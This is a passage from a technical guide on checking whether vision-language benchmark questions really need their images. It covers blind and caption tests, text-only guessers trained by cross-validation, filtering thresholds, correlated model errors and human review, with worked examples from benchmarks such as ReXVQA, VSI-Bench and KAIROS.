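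A general caption was nearly enough for MIA-Bench, and letting the captioner see the question added little. On OCR-BenchV2, seeing the question added 15.5 points, because a general description of a dense page is unlikely to include the number a question asks about. Plain text extraction didn't help, even on OCR-BenchV2. When a program added the layout and tables, the score there rose to 35.0, so the reader needed to know where the words were as well as what they said. The differences of a few points on MMMU and MMMU-Pro are well within the margins of error.

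The paper also assigns each question to the first kind of evidence that led to a right answer, and treats each kind's share of questions as its contribution. This counts lucky guesses as contributions from the evidence. On MMMU-Pro, text extraction led to the first right answer on 9% of questions but raised accuracy by only one point, so the reader must also have wrongly answered about 8% of questions that it had answered correctly with no image. Much of that change was probably guessing. Averaging accuracy over repeated attempts would be more reliable than counting first successes.

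Video benchmarks show a similar split. *Cambrian-S* (2025) tested one model with no video, with 32 frames and with captions of 32 frames. On VideoMMMU, which uses educational videos, the model scored 25.0% with no video, 31.9% with the frames and 40.1% with the captions. On MVBench, which tests understanding of actions and changes over time, the corresponding scores were 19.6%, 55.4% and 47.7%. The frames were also better than the captions on VSI-Bench, which asks about distances and positions in a room, but only by 4 points.

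### Captions that accompany scientific figures

Figures in scientific papers already have captions, and a model normally receives both together. The caption may give the conditions of an experiment without describing the picture. The test then checks whether the figure adds anything needed to answer the question.

Li and colleagues used this test as a filter. They gave DeepSeek-V3 each question with its four options and the figure's caption, but not the figure. If it answered wrongly, they tested o4-mini under the same conditions, and they kept the question only if both models answered wrongly. Together with the earlier check against the source paragraphs, this reduced 261,116 questions to 55,372. A further check with the figure left 20,272.

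To test the filter, they examined 50 questions it had rejected. The filter had correctly rejected 33 of them (66%), because a reader could get or reasonably infer the answer from the caption, general knowledge or the options. The other 17 (34%) were valid visual questions that a model had answered by luck. With a sample of 50, the true share of correct rejections could be from about 52% to 78%.

The high loss is unsurprising, because if both models guess at random among four options, at least one of them will be right on about 44% of the questions. Li and colleagues had o4-mini answer three times in the later check with the figure, and repeated attempts would have helped here too. The loss was acceptable to them because they were making training data and had plenty of questions. It would be too high for a builder whose experts have spent half an hour on each question.

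The manual check covered only rejected questions, so it doesn't show how many questions answerable from the caption passed the filter. Some indirect evidence comes from graduate students who rated how much questions depended on seeing the figure, using 200 questions from each of three datasets. VeriSciQA scored 4.40 out of 5, compared with 4.35 for SPIQA and 4.17 for ArXivQA, two earlier datasets of questions about scientific figures. The advantage over SPIQA is too small to show that the filter made much difference.

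### Searching the rest of the paper

The body text of a paper may also answer a question about one of its figures, since authors usually state their main results in words. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DR PIXEL*, checked for this while building a benchmark of 500 questions about scientific papers. They kept a question based on a figure or table only if a text-only model searched the body text four times and still failed to answer it, and a question based on ordinary text only if the same model succeeded.

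An earlier filter had removed more than three quarters of the questions that reached it because their answers followed from general expectations about machine-learning papers, such as that the proposed method performs best. The search of the body text then reduced the pool from 3.35% to 2.82% of all drafted questions, and the reverse check on text questions reduced it to 2.33%.

The reverse check also gives a rough idea of how good the searcher was. Text questions make up 43% of the finished benchmark. If their share was similar after the automatic checks, the searcher failed to find answers that were in the text for about a third of the text questions it received. It probably also missed some figure questions whose answers were also in the text, and those questions would have passed as needing the figure. When the builder knows which paper a question comes from, giving the model the paper's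 full text without its figures is safer than relying on a search.

A program can often copy a table into text with its rows and columns intact, as Hu and colleagues did for the text-based systems they compared with their own. A question may therefore need the table but not a picture of it. To find out, the builder can run the test once without the tables in the text and once with them. Questions that a model can answer only when the tables are included test whether it can use a table, but not whether it can read one from an image.

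## Training a text-only model to find hidden patterns

Blind tests and caption tests both miss patterns specific to a single benchmark, because a prompted model can use only what it learned beforehand. It can guess that bananas are yellow, but it has no way to detect that "four" is the usual answer to one benchmark's counting questions, or that the model that wrote the options phrased the right ones slightly differently from the wrong ones. A model trained on enough of the benchmark's questions and answers can learn both patterns.

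A trained guesser is a text-only model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers, without the images, to see how many other answers it can predict.

### How much prompting can miss

*Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on video. Each question is about what one road user does, such as turning or changing lanes, in a ten-second clip seen from above. Gemini 2.5 phrased the correct manoeuvre as an answer and wrote three wrong options. The right answer appeared equally often in every position, and a manual check of a sample found no obvious clues such as length. Without the video, the best of three prompted models scored 38.1%, 13 points above chance.

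They then trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on these questions with their videos, and blanked out the video during testing. Some questions include the option "agent not visible", which is a sensible answer to a blank video, so the questions without it are the informative ones. The model answered 91.9% of these correctly, up from 23.4% before training. The leak was therefore at least 67 points above chance, about five times the estimate from prompting.

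When Kulgod and colleagues replaced the wrong options with right answers to other questions and retrained the model, its score without the video fell to 27.9%. This is a big improvement, but the test may understate how well a model can still guess from the text. The model had the video during training, so it was less likely to learn weak patterns in the text. Training a model without the video is a stricter test because the model can learn only from the text.

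### The procedure

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, describe a method that doesn't need a separate training set. It uses cross-validation, in which a model answers each question after training only on other questions:

1. Divide the questions at random into five groups, called folds, keeping all questions about the same image together.
2. Train a text-only model on four of the folds, using the questions, options and right answers.
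3. Have it answer the questions in the fifth fold, and record the probability it gives to each right answer.
4. Repeat until every fold has been held out once, starting from the untrained model each time.
5. Compare the guesser's overall accuracy with that of the same model before training.
6. Rank the questions by the probabilities from step 3, remove or rewrite a small batch from the top, and run the whole procedure again.

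The loop ends when no question scores above a chosen threshold, or when removing more questions would leave the benchmark too small. As an extra precaution, the builder keeps each image's questions together so that the guesser can't learn from one question that a photograph shows four bananas and use that fact to answer another.

Brown and colleagues call the per-question score s(x). Their main guesser is Qwen2-7B, an open language model, and they train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They say five folds take about 20 minutes per benchmark on four A100 GPUs.

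Their second guesser is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It uses features that the builder chooses, such as the object in the question or how often each option was right in the training folds. It runs on an ordinary processor and shows which features it relied on, but it is hard to apply to questions that don't follow a template. The features must not use the answer to the held-out question. For example, "how often this question's right answer occurs for this pair of objects" would reveal part of the answer. Brown and colleagues list features of this kind for one benchmark and exclude them from the scores they report.

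### An example with counting questions

A program writes 100 questions of the form "How many mugs are on the shelf?", each with the options one, two, three and four. It tends to select crowded photographs, so the answer is four for 50 questions, three for 25, two for 15 and one for 10. A prompted model that always guesses two will score 15%, below the 25% expected by chance, so the builder will see no problem.

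For simplicity, each fold of 20 questions has the same mix of answers. The guesser trains on 80 questions, 40 of which have the answer "four", and learns to give "four" a probability of 0.50, "three" 0.25, "two" 0.15 and "one" 0.10. It answers "four" to all 20 held-out questions and gets 10 right. Over the five folds it scores 50%, twice the chance level.

Every question with the answer "four" now has an s(x) of 0.50. If the builder deletes all 50 of them at once, "three" becomes the answer to 25 of the remaining 50 questions, and a new guesser will still score 50%. If the builder deletes only 25, a new guesser scores about 33% on the remaining 75. The next batch then has to include questions with the answer "three" as well. Deleting ten questions with each answer leaves 55, on which a new guesser scores about 27%.

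Each deleted question needs the image, since nobody can count the mugs without looking. The text-only model could guess the answers because the mix of answers was uneven, so s(x) depends on the rest of the benchmark as well as on the question itself. If more photographs are available, adding some with one or two mugs fixes this without deleting any questions.

### Results on five benchmarks

Brown and colleagues compared the trained guesser with the same model before training:

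| Benchmark | Material | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Video, template questions | +17.9 points |
| CV-Bench | Images, template questions | +13.1 points |
| MMStar | Images | +5.4 points |
| VideoMME | Video | +4.1 points |
| MMMU | Images | −0.7 points |

These figures are from the paper's October 2026 revision. The original version used Qwen2.5-7B and reported much larger gains, of 31.4 points on VSI-Bench and 33.3 on CV-Bench. The gain therefore depends on the text-only model and the set-up, so benchmarks should be compared only when both are the same.

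GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without their images, so MMMU's result on this test doesn't mean that its questions need them. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer these questions from general knowledge, not from patterns in the test set. That is probably right, although the version they pruned has only 900 questions on many different subjects, which may be too few for a model to learn patterns within each subject. A benchmark can pass this test and fail the prompted blind test, or the reverse, so its builder needs to run both.

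On VSI-Bench questions that ask for an object's longest dimension in centimetres, the random forest scored 61.4%, with partial credit for near misses, while a baseline using common answers scored 29.9%. Almost all the forest's success came from one feature, the average size of that kind of object in the training folds. The kettles in VSI-Bench average 23.8 cm, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 cm, so "24" is nearly always a good answer. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm, with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so their size is much harder to guess. Brown and colleagues suggest dropping objects whose sizes hardly vary, or choosing examples of more varied sizes.

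Template questions don't have to leak this much. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark of body movements in video from head-mounted cameras, also uses templates, but it corrects grammatical errors that might have given away the right option. The paper reports that a text-only model trained on SOMA's full training set scored close to chance on the benchmark, and that a model also given video and motion data scored up to 16.65 points higher. This is a good result, but the test could detect only patterns that the training set and the benchmark share. Cross-validation on the benchmark itself could also find patterns that occur only there.

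A score near chance is weaker evidence on a small benchmark because the guesser has fewer questions to learn from. With 300 questions, it trains on only 240 at a time. If the benchmark is automatically generated, its builder can generate several thousand extra questions with the same pipeline and use them only to train the guesser.

### A debiased version of VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues used random-forest scores to remove 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, or 54%. They named the remaining set VSI-Bench-Debiased and tested several models on both versions of the benchmark. They tested one of these models, LLaVA-Video-7B, both as released and after training on VSI-Train-10k, a set of similar questions.

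| Model | Blind score, original | Blind score, debiased | Multimodal gain, original | Multimodal gain, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 46.9 | 32.3 | 19.2 | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, trained on similar questions | 44.7 | 32.0 | 12.4 | 16.7 |
| InternVL3-9B | 32.5 | 28.2 | 11.1 | 13.2 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 32.5 | 25.1 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, as released | 25.9 | 20.2 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
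| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 27.0 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 8.5 |

The gain rose most for the two models with the highest blind scores on the original and hardly changed for most of the others. This is consistent with the removed patterns mainly helping models that had learned them.

Some types of question lost far more items than others, from 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction to 2% of the easy ones. This change in the mix of question types could have raised the gain by itself, but when Brown and colleagues removed the same number of each type at random, the trained LLaVA-Video's gain stayed at 12.4 points. The choice of questions within each type therefore mattered.

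An automatic version of the loop did less well. The original effort had involved strategies tailored to each question type. When the automatic version removed as many questions of each type, it raised the same model's gain to 14.5 or 14.7 points, depending on the random seed. Another run removed 1,000 questions without regard to type, except that it ranked multiple-choice and numerical questions separately. The average s(x) of the remaining questions fell steadily as the run removed more, but the gain was still 12.4 points. A falling guesser score is therefore not enough to show that a benchmark has improved. The builder should also measure the gain of a model that played no part in choosing the questions.

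The selected questions also depend on which model does the guessing. The 200 questions selected with the language model and the 1,000 selected with the random forest had only 68 in common, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The two methods used somewhat different ranking scores, which may explain part of the disagreement. But when Brown and colleagues changed only the language model, from Qwen2-7B to LLaMA-3-8B, about 40% of the top 1,000 questions still changed.

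### ReXVQA: questions written from X-ray reports

The most striking result from a trained text-only model is on *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a set of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. Pal and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the radiologists' reports, not the X-rays, so that it would not invent findings from the images. GPT-4o turned each report into bullet points, and then turned those into questions, answers and wrong options.

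Radiologists reviewed sample questions as the prompt went through twelve major versions. In an early sample of 120 questions, 10.8% had more than one right answer, mostly questions about which finding was absent, because reports don't list every absent finding. After corrections, a later study of 300 questions found only two errors. Automatic checks also looked for questions that could be answered by an internet search or simple recall. None of the checks that Pal and colleagues describe tested whether a model could answer the questions without the X-rays.

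Their results contain a hint that it could. Phi-3.5, a small vision-language model, scored 79.5% on questions about absent findings but only 36.4% on those about present findings. A model this poor at recognising what an X-ray shows is unlikely to be good at seeing what is missing, so the text probably helped. Radiologists routinely note the absence of a few common problems, such as fluid around the lungs, and these may often be the right answers. The evidence is imperfect because Phi-3.5's published overall score, 47.5%, is about ten points lower than its scores on the separate tasks imply.

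Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public training questions without the X-rays. The model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions. They trained and tested the model on one small Nvidia computer.

On the held-out test, the guesser scored higher than all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The radiologists were presumably the three residents (doctors still in specialist training) in Pal and colleagues' study, who scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% on 200 cases, an average of about 71%. The guesser also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. ReXVQA supplies an explanation with each question, so the guesser may have learned to imitate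 these explanations.

### Whether other models use the same patterns

The comparison was uneven because the guesser had trained on 100,000 questions from the same pipeline as the test, while the residents, and perhaps most of the models, had not. Anyone unfamiliar with the patterns in GPT-4o's questions can't use them to guess the answers. The result shows that ReXVQA's text contains patterns that predict its answers, but not that the other models used those patterns.

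MedGemma, a medical vision-language model from Google, scored 83.8% on the residents' cases. Pal and colleagues called this a milestone because it beat the best resident by more than six points. MedGemma may well have earned that score by reading the X-rays. But if a model that never received an X-ray can also beat the residents' average, a high score on ReXVQA does not by itself show that a model can read X-rays.

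A text-only model may be able to beat a vision-language model even without training on the benchmark. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only medical model scored 55.3% on a different set of chest X-ray questions, higher than two vision-language models, LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4 (46.6%).

A fairer comparison would train one vision-language model on the same questions and test it with and without the images. Brown and colleagues did this for video when they trained LLaVA-Video-7B on questions similar to those in VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it. The model could therefore have gained most of the improvement from the text alone. It may still have used the video when it had it, but the 20.4-point rise is poor evidence that its visual perception improved.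 The same doubt applies to any model trained on a benchmark's public training set.

### Patterns that are true of the world

Some of what a text-only model learns is true of the world, such as that most kettles are about 24 cm long or that some diseases are more common than others. Making a diagnosis partly involves using knowledge of how common diseases are, as with the pathology questions discussed earlier.

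Even a true pattern can make accuracy misleading. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of CT and MRI scans, MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen" when it had no scan, so it was right on nearly all the normal cases and wrong on most of the abnormal ones. Builders should therefore report a guesser's accuracy separately for each common answer, because the average can hide a model that gives the same answer every time. *Hidden Sensitivity in Spatial Reasoning Evaluation* found a similar problem in VSI-Bench, where scores depend strongly on the kind of object and the value of the right answer.

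The builder can test whether a text-only model relies on facts about the world or on the question writer's habits by having one model rewrite all the options in the same style and then training a new text-only model on them. Rewriting removes differences in phrasing but doesn't change how common each disease is, so any drop in accuracy comes from the phrasing. A second text-only model that receives only the names of the findings in the options would show how accurately a model can guess from frequencies alone.

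Those frequencies may still not match the ones in a hospital. Fluid around the lungs occurs in some share of real patients, but GPT-4o and its prompt largely determined how often that finding is the right option in ReXVQA. More than a third of the questions ask about absent findings, and no clinic sees patients in that proportion. If a benchmark is meant to test diagnosis, its builder can keep the frequencies that match hospital records, correct the others, and publish the trained text-only model's score as a baseline. If it is meant to test whether a model can see a finding, each answer should be right about equally often, even though real patients are not evenly divided.

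## Choosing which questions to remove and checking the rest

The tests show which models answered which questions correctly without seeing the image. The builder then needs a rule for deciding which questions to remove, such as deleting every question that at least three of five models got right. Some rules delete many good questions that models guessed by luck. Almost any rule also raises the share of wrong answers in the answer key, so people have to check the questions that remain.

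### How many good questions luck removes

Suppose a four-option question can't be answered without its image, so every model given only the text picks at random. Each model is wrong 75% of the time, and three independent models are all wrong 0.75³ = 42.2% of the time. A rule that deletes a question if any of three models is right therefore deletes 57.8% of such questions. With five models, it deletes 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76.3%.

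Requiring a majority of guessers to be right reduces this loss. By luck, exactly three of five guessers are right 8.8% of the time, exactly four 1.5% and all five 0.1%, so removing questions that at least three guessers get right deletes 10.4% of good questions.

However, a majority rule misses more of the questions that models can partly guess. If the wording lets every model rule out two of the four options, each model is right half the time. A rule that deletes a question when any of five models is right removes 97% of these questions, but the majority rule removes only 50%.

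### Why the guesses are not independent

These figures apply only if the guesses are independent. A model may give the same answer every time, in which case the builder learns no more from ten attempts than from one.

Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. A Llama vision-language model and a related Llama language model chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. More accurate models tended to agree more.

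*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much this overlap matters when models judge text. The errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.391. With k models, the equivalent number of independent votes is k/(1 + (k − 1) × correlation), so the nine models are equivalent to 2.18 votes, and five such models to about two. The correlation may differ when models guess about missing images, but it is unlikely to be zero.

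The table shows how often several rules would delete a four-option question that needs its image. MMStar, MMMU-Pro, MMGist and KAIROS used these rules.

| A question is deleted if | All guesses independent | Each model repeats one guess | All models share one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three models is right | 57.8% | 57.8% | 25% |
| Any of five models is right | 76.3% | 76.3% | 25% |
| At least three of five are right (KAIROS) | 10.4% | 10.4% | 25% |
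| At least three of eight are right (MMStar) | 32.1% | 32.1% | 25% |
| At least three of four are each right in six or more of ten attempts (MMMU-Pro) | 0.003% | 5.1% | 25% |
| Five models average over 50% in eight attempts each (MMGist) | 0.02% | 10.4% | 25% |

A builder can use the models' answers to estimate how many questions that need their image are removed because of lucky guesses. When a majority of models choose the same option on such a question, that option has about a one in four chance of being right. If a majority agrees on 60% of all questions, the filter therefore removes at most about 15% of the full set by luck. The true figure is probably lower, because models also agree on questions they can answer without the image.

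Shared guesses also affect which questions remain. If every model guesses that bananas are yellow, the filter deletes questions about yellow bananas and keeps those about green ones. The obvious answer is then always wrong, and a model that learns to avoid it can guess correctly 33% of the time instead of 25% on questions with four options. Training a new guesser on the remaining questions would show whether this has happened.

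Adding models to a majority vote doesn't necessarily make it better at detecting questions that don't need the image. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested models on legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. A majority rule can likewise keep a question that the strongest model could answer from the text alone. Questions that one strong model answers correctly without the image in nearly every attempt, with the options reordered each time, are worth checking separately.

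### The rules behind MMStar and MMMU-Pro

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* built MMStar in 2024 from 22,401 questions in six existing benchmarks. It kept only the questions that at most two of eight text-only models answered correctly, which left 11,607, or 52%. Three experts then selected 1,500 of these, 250 for each of six abilities, such as fine-grained perception and mathematics. They used the results of 16 vision-language models to include a range of difficulty.

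If the eight models had guessed independently among four options, luck would account for about half of the deletions. This estimate is rough because some questions had a different number of options and models sometimes refused to answer.

The paper also reports that text-only models scored close to chance on the finished benchmark, and presents this as evidence that the questions need their images. For the eight models used in the filtering, the filtering rule almost guarantees this result. It kept only questions that at most two of the eight answered correctly, so the models' average can't exceed 25% unless their answers change. Their average was about 19%, below the chance level of 24.6%.

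The other 14 text-only models provide better evidence because they were not used for filtering. The best of them scored 26.4%. However, none had more than 13 billion parameters, while all the open models used for filtering had at least 20 billion. A strong model from outside the panel would have been a more convincing test.

*MMMU-Pro* used fewer models but more attempts. Four text-only models answered each question in MMMU ten times, and had to choose an option even if they said they needed the image. *MMMU-Pro* removed a question if at least three of the four models answered it correctly more than five times. It then randomly selected 60 of the remaining questions from each of 30 subjects. Experts removed 70 of these 1,800 questions for having no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.

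This rule deletes far fewer questions because of lucky guesses than MMStar's does, even if each model repeats its guesses. However, it keeps a question that two of the four models answer correctly every time.

The right threshold also depends on the answer format and the number of models. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026) ran blind tests with 27 models on 33 datasets. For most free-form questions about charts and documents, a right answer from a single model was enough to discard the question. The threshold was higher for counting questions, because small numbers are easy to guess.

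If 27 models guess among four options, an average of 6.75 will answer correctly, so a threshold of six would discard most good questions. The paper uses six for the puzzle benchmark LogicVista, which is defensible only if the scoring makes lucky answers much rarer. One way to do this is to require a model to answer correctly in every rotation of the options, as the paper does in its main scoring of questions that must stay multiple-choice.

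Removing questions that models answer correctly with the image selects hard questions, but it doesn't show that those questions need their images. It also removes easy questions that do need them. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, deleted every question that any of four vision-language models answered correctly with the image, which left 3,466 of 68,214.

### KAIROS: from 25,707 drafts to 2,870 questions

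In *KAIROS*, Ming, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied a majority rule to automatically generated questions about video. A vision-language model described each video second by second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote four-option questions from the descriptions. The wrong options came from other moments in the same video.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 4 31B then answered all 25,707 draft questions from the text alone. At least three of the five models were right on 19,430 questions, which left 6,277, or 24%.

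Lucky guesses explain little of this loss. If the models either knew the answer or guessed independently, the filter deleted about 700 good questions. If their guesses always matched, it deleted about 2,100. Either way, roughly 70% of the drafts were answerable without the video, even though the wrong options came from real scenes.

At least two people then watched the video for each remaining question. They checked that the question was clear, that its answer was the only correct option, and that it couldn't easily be answered without the video. Only questions that every reviewer approved stayed in the benchmark, leaving 2,870 questions about 820 videos. The reviewers rejected 54% of the questions that had passed the earlier vote.

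Ming and colleagues then tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the videos, on 500 questions from KAIROS and 500 from each of nine other video benchmarks. The last column is corrected for lucky guesses, using the same calculation as earlier.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Blind accuracy | Points above chance | Estimated share answerable from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Bench | 14.6% | 50.2% | 35.6 | 42% |
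| DeVE-QA | 20.0% | 53.6% | 33.6 | 42% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 53.6% | 33.6 | 42% |
| LongVideoBench | 25.0% | 56.0% | 31.0 | 41% |
| Video-Holmes | 16.7% | 47.6% | 30.9 | 37% |
| Video-MME | 25.0% | 54.8% | 29.8 | 40% |
| HourVideo | 20.0% | 39.0% | 19.0 | 24% |
| MVBench | 28.5% | 41.0% | 12.6 | 18% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 37.4% | 12.4 | 17% |
| KAIROS | 25.0% | 34.6% | 9.6 | 13% |

KAIROS has the lowest figure, but with 500 questions its accuracy has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points. The sample is too small to show that KAIROS leaks less than LVBench or MVBench. The gap between KAIROS and the other seven benchmarks is much clearer.

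The comparison also favours KAIROS because Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the five models used to filter it. If Gemini had only guessed, and repeated its earlier answers in this test, its expected score on the surviving questions would be about 21%, not 25%, because the filter had already removed many of the questions it guessed correctly. Gemini was also told that there was no video and allowed very little reasoning, both of which can lower blind accuracy. The 34.6% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

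Ming and colleagues acknowledge the remaining leak and attribute it to the wording. Their questions identify a moment by describing it, because a timestamp would reveal where to look. KAIROS questions and options average 144 words, more than in any of the other benchmarks except EgoSchema. Shorter descriptions would give away less but could make it unclear which moment a question is about.

Like tuning options against a model, the filter may also have lowered the scores of the models that took part. It keeps questions on which their text-based guesses tend to be wrong, so a model loses points if it falls back on those guesses when unsure about the video. Gemma 4 31B scored 38.2% on KAIROS with the video, below the much smaller InternVL3.5-8B at 40.8%. On the still images of *MMGist*, which neither model helped to filter, Gemma was about 15 points ahead. This isn't proof, because the two models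 may differ in how well they handle video.

### Filtering concentrates wrong answer keys

A question with a wrong answer key is likely to survive a blind filter. A model that works out the true answer from the text is marked wrong, so the question appears to need its image.

Take 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys. Suppose the filter removes 60% of the 950 sound questions and 10% of the faulty ones:

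| | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound questions | 950 | 570 | 380 |
| Wrong keys | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Error rate | 5.0% | | 10.6% |

The filter removed five errors but more than doubled the error rate, because it removed a larger share of the sound questions. The more sound questions a filter removes, the higher the error rate rises. If 5% of the KAIROS drafts had wrong answer keys and the vote removed 10.4% of those, about 18% of the 6,277 remaining questions would have had wrong keys before human review.

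Wrong answer keys are easier to filter out when models would guess them without the image. If the key is "yellow" for a photograph of green bananas, the models will guess "yellow" and the filter will remove the question. Most of the wrong keys that remain will be ones that few models would guess.

Filtering out easy questions has a similar effect. *MMGist* started with 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. It removed 9,465 that models could answer without the image, and then almost 5,000 that nearly all models answered correctly with it. Reviewers confirmed faults in 1,569 (18%) of the remaining 8,831 questions, including wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and unreliable scoring. Nobody reviewed the deleted questions in the same way, so the original error rate is unknown.

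*MMMU-Pro* may have the same problem, despite its expert review. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* found that every model it tested failed the same 855 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions, even with the images. GPT-5.2 then judged that 420 of these, or 24% of the benchmark, were ambiguous, had a wrong answer key or had images too low in resolution. The share for the diagram benchmark AI2D was 4%. The 24% may be too high, because GPT-5.2 was instructed to reject a question when in doubt and no person checked its decisions. There is no matching figure for the original MMMU, so the filter may not be the cause.

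The error rate that matters is therefore the one after filtering, although an earlier check is still useful. *KMMMU* verified its pool of 68,214 questions before filtering and kept 5% of them. If 1% of the pool still had wrong answer keys, and all of those questions survived filtering, they would make up about 20% of the final benchmark.

### What reviewers need to do

The KAIROS reviewers judged whether a question needed the video after they had watched it. By then it is hard to tell what they would have guessed, and Ming and colleagues report no attempt by people to answer without the video. A better review starts without the image:

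1. The reviewer answers from the question and options alone, and notes how sure they are and why.
2. The reviewer looks at the image and answers again, still without seeing the key.
3. The reviewer compares this second answer with the key, and checks whether any other option could also be right.
4. The reviewer marks the part of the image that settles the answer, or reports that nothing does.

If the reviewer confidently gives the right answer at the first step, the text usually gives too much away, and the reviewer's reason can help in rewriting the question. A disagreement at the third step points to a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a mistake by the reviewer, so a second person should look at it. The fourth step identifies questions that can't be answered because the image is too blurred or incomplete.

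A reviewer's failure to guess the answer is much weaker evidence. Models often guess better than people, and Asadi and colleagues argue that people can't find every clue by hand because some are patterns in the structure of the whole benchmark. A reviewer's failure therefore shouldn't outweigh evidence that a model can reliably answer the question without the image.

Reviewing a sample estimates the error rate but doesn't correct errors outside the sample. In the example above, a sample of 100 from the 425 surviving questions would contain about 11 wrong keys, leaving about 34 among the unchecked questions. If reviewers can't check everything, they should start with questions that every model gets wrong even with the image and questions where most models agree on an answer that differs from the key. *MMGist* used both signs, among others, to choose questions for closer review.

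*LIME* (Zhu, Zang and colleagues, 2024) also started with questions that no model could answer. GPT-4V checked them first, and people then reviewed the ones it accepted. This saves time, but people never see the good questions that GPT-4V rejects.

Requiring unanimous approval also removes sound questions. If two reviewers each independently reject 15% of sound questions by mistake, only 72% survive. That loss may be acceptable for machine-written drafts, but a third reviewer should settle disagreements over questions that took an expert half an hour to write. Reviewers should also check some of the deleted questions, as was done for VeriSciQA, where about a third of the sampled deletions were valid.

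### Removing, rewriting or labelling

Removal works best when new questions are easy to produce. KAIROS could discard 89% of its drafts because a model had written them. Even then, removal can change what the benchmark measures. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that filtering out the examples a model gets right can leave the benchmark with no test of some skills the task requires, because that model can already handle them.

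*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that, on text benchmarks, stronger models tended to remove more examples in the first round of filtering. A builder can therefore get quite different benchmarks from the same pool of questions, depending on when they filter it and with which models.

Subjects that rely on general knowledge usually lose the most questions. After all its filters, *MMGist* kept 96.0% of the questions from ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, but only 15.7% of those from MMMU. In *LIME*, the text-only check removed many questions from the science benchmarks ScienceQA and AI2D. Filtering therefore gives science less weight in the overall score and puzzles more.

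Drawing equal numbers of questions from each subject, as MMMU-Pro did, restores the balance between subjects but not the mix of question types within each subject. A biology section might still have 60 questions after filtering but have lost most of the ones that combine a diagram with textbook knowledge.

Many such questions are worth rewriting. One MMMU question shows a virus infecting a bacterium and asks for the names of five labelled stages. A text-only Llama model answered correctly by assigning the stages to labels A to E in the usual order of infection. Reordering the labels on the picture would fix this, because answering would then require looking at the picture as well as knowing the biology.

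Replacing the options is another way to rewrite a question. As with MicroVQA, however, a lower score afterwards doesn't prove that the question now depends more on its image. MMMU-Pro's extra options lowered GPT-4o's accuracy with the images from 64.7% to 54.0%, but the lower chance of guessing correctly would alone account for nearly six of those 10.7 points.

Removing the answer options makes lucky guesses rare. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* did this for AI2D, and average accuracy with the images fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. But one AI2D question is how many stages a mosquito's development has, which a model can answer without the options or the diagram. Rewritten questions therefore need a new blind test and another human review.

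Labelling suits questions that are meant to test both knowledge and image reading and would lose their purpose if rewritten, such as the pathology questions discussed earlier. The builder can keep such a question and publish how often each model answered it without the image. Users can then apply a stricter or looser rule, and later builders can add results from stronger models.

Labels are easy to ignore, however, and most people will quote the benchmark's default score. If a benchmark claims to test vision, that score should exclude the questions that models reliably answer without the image, and a separate score should cover the full set.

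## Checking that the relevant part of the image changes the answer

A question that every model fails without its image needs something from that image, but not necessarily the detail it asks about. For example, "Is there a kettle in the picture?" passes a blind test because a model can only guess without the picture. But a model shown a picture so blurred that the kettle is a grey smudge can still recognise a kitchen and answer "yes", because most kitchens have a kettle.

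*Seeing without Looking* measured how much of the picture seven open models needed. The table gives the range of their accuracies. The last column is the paper's "no image" condition, in which the models received none of the picture.

| Benchmark | Normal | Half black | Three quarters black | 75% noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object present?) | 94–98% | 85–89% | 76–81% | 54–75% | 50–57% |
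| A-OKVQA (knowledge questions about pictures) | 77–90% | 69–79% | 64–72% | 64–73% | 38–51% |
| MME (mixed yes/no questions) | 79–92% | 71–86% | 66–81% | 71–81% | 50–56% |

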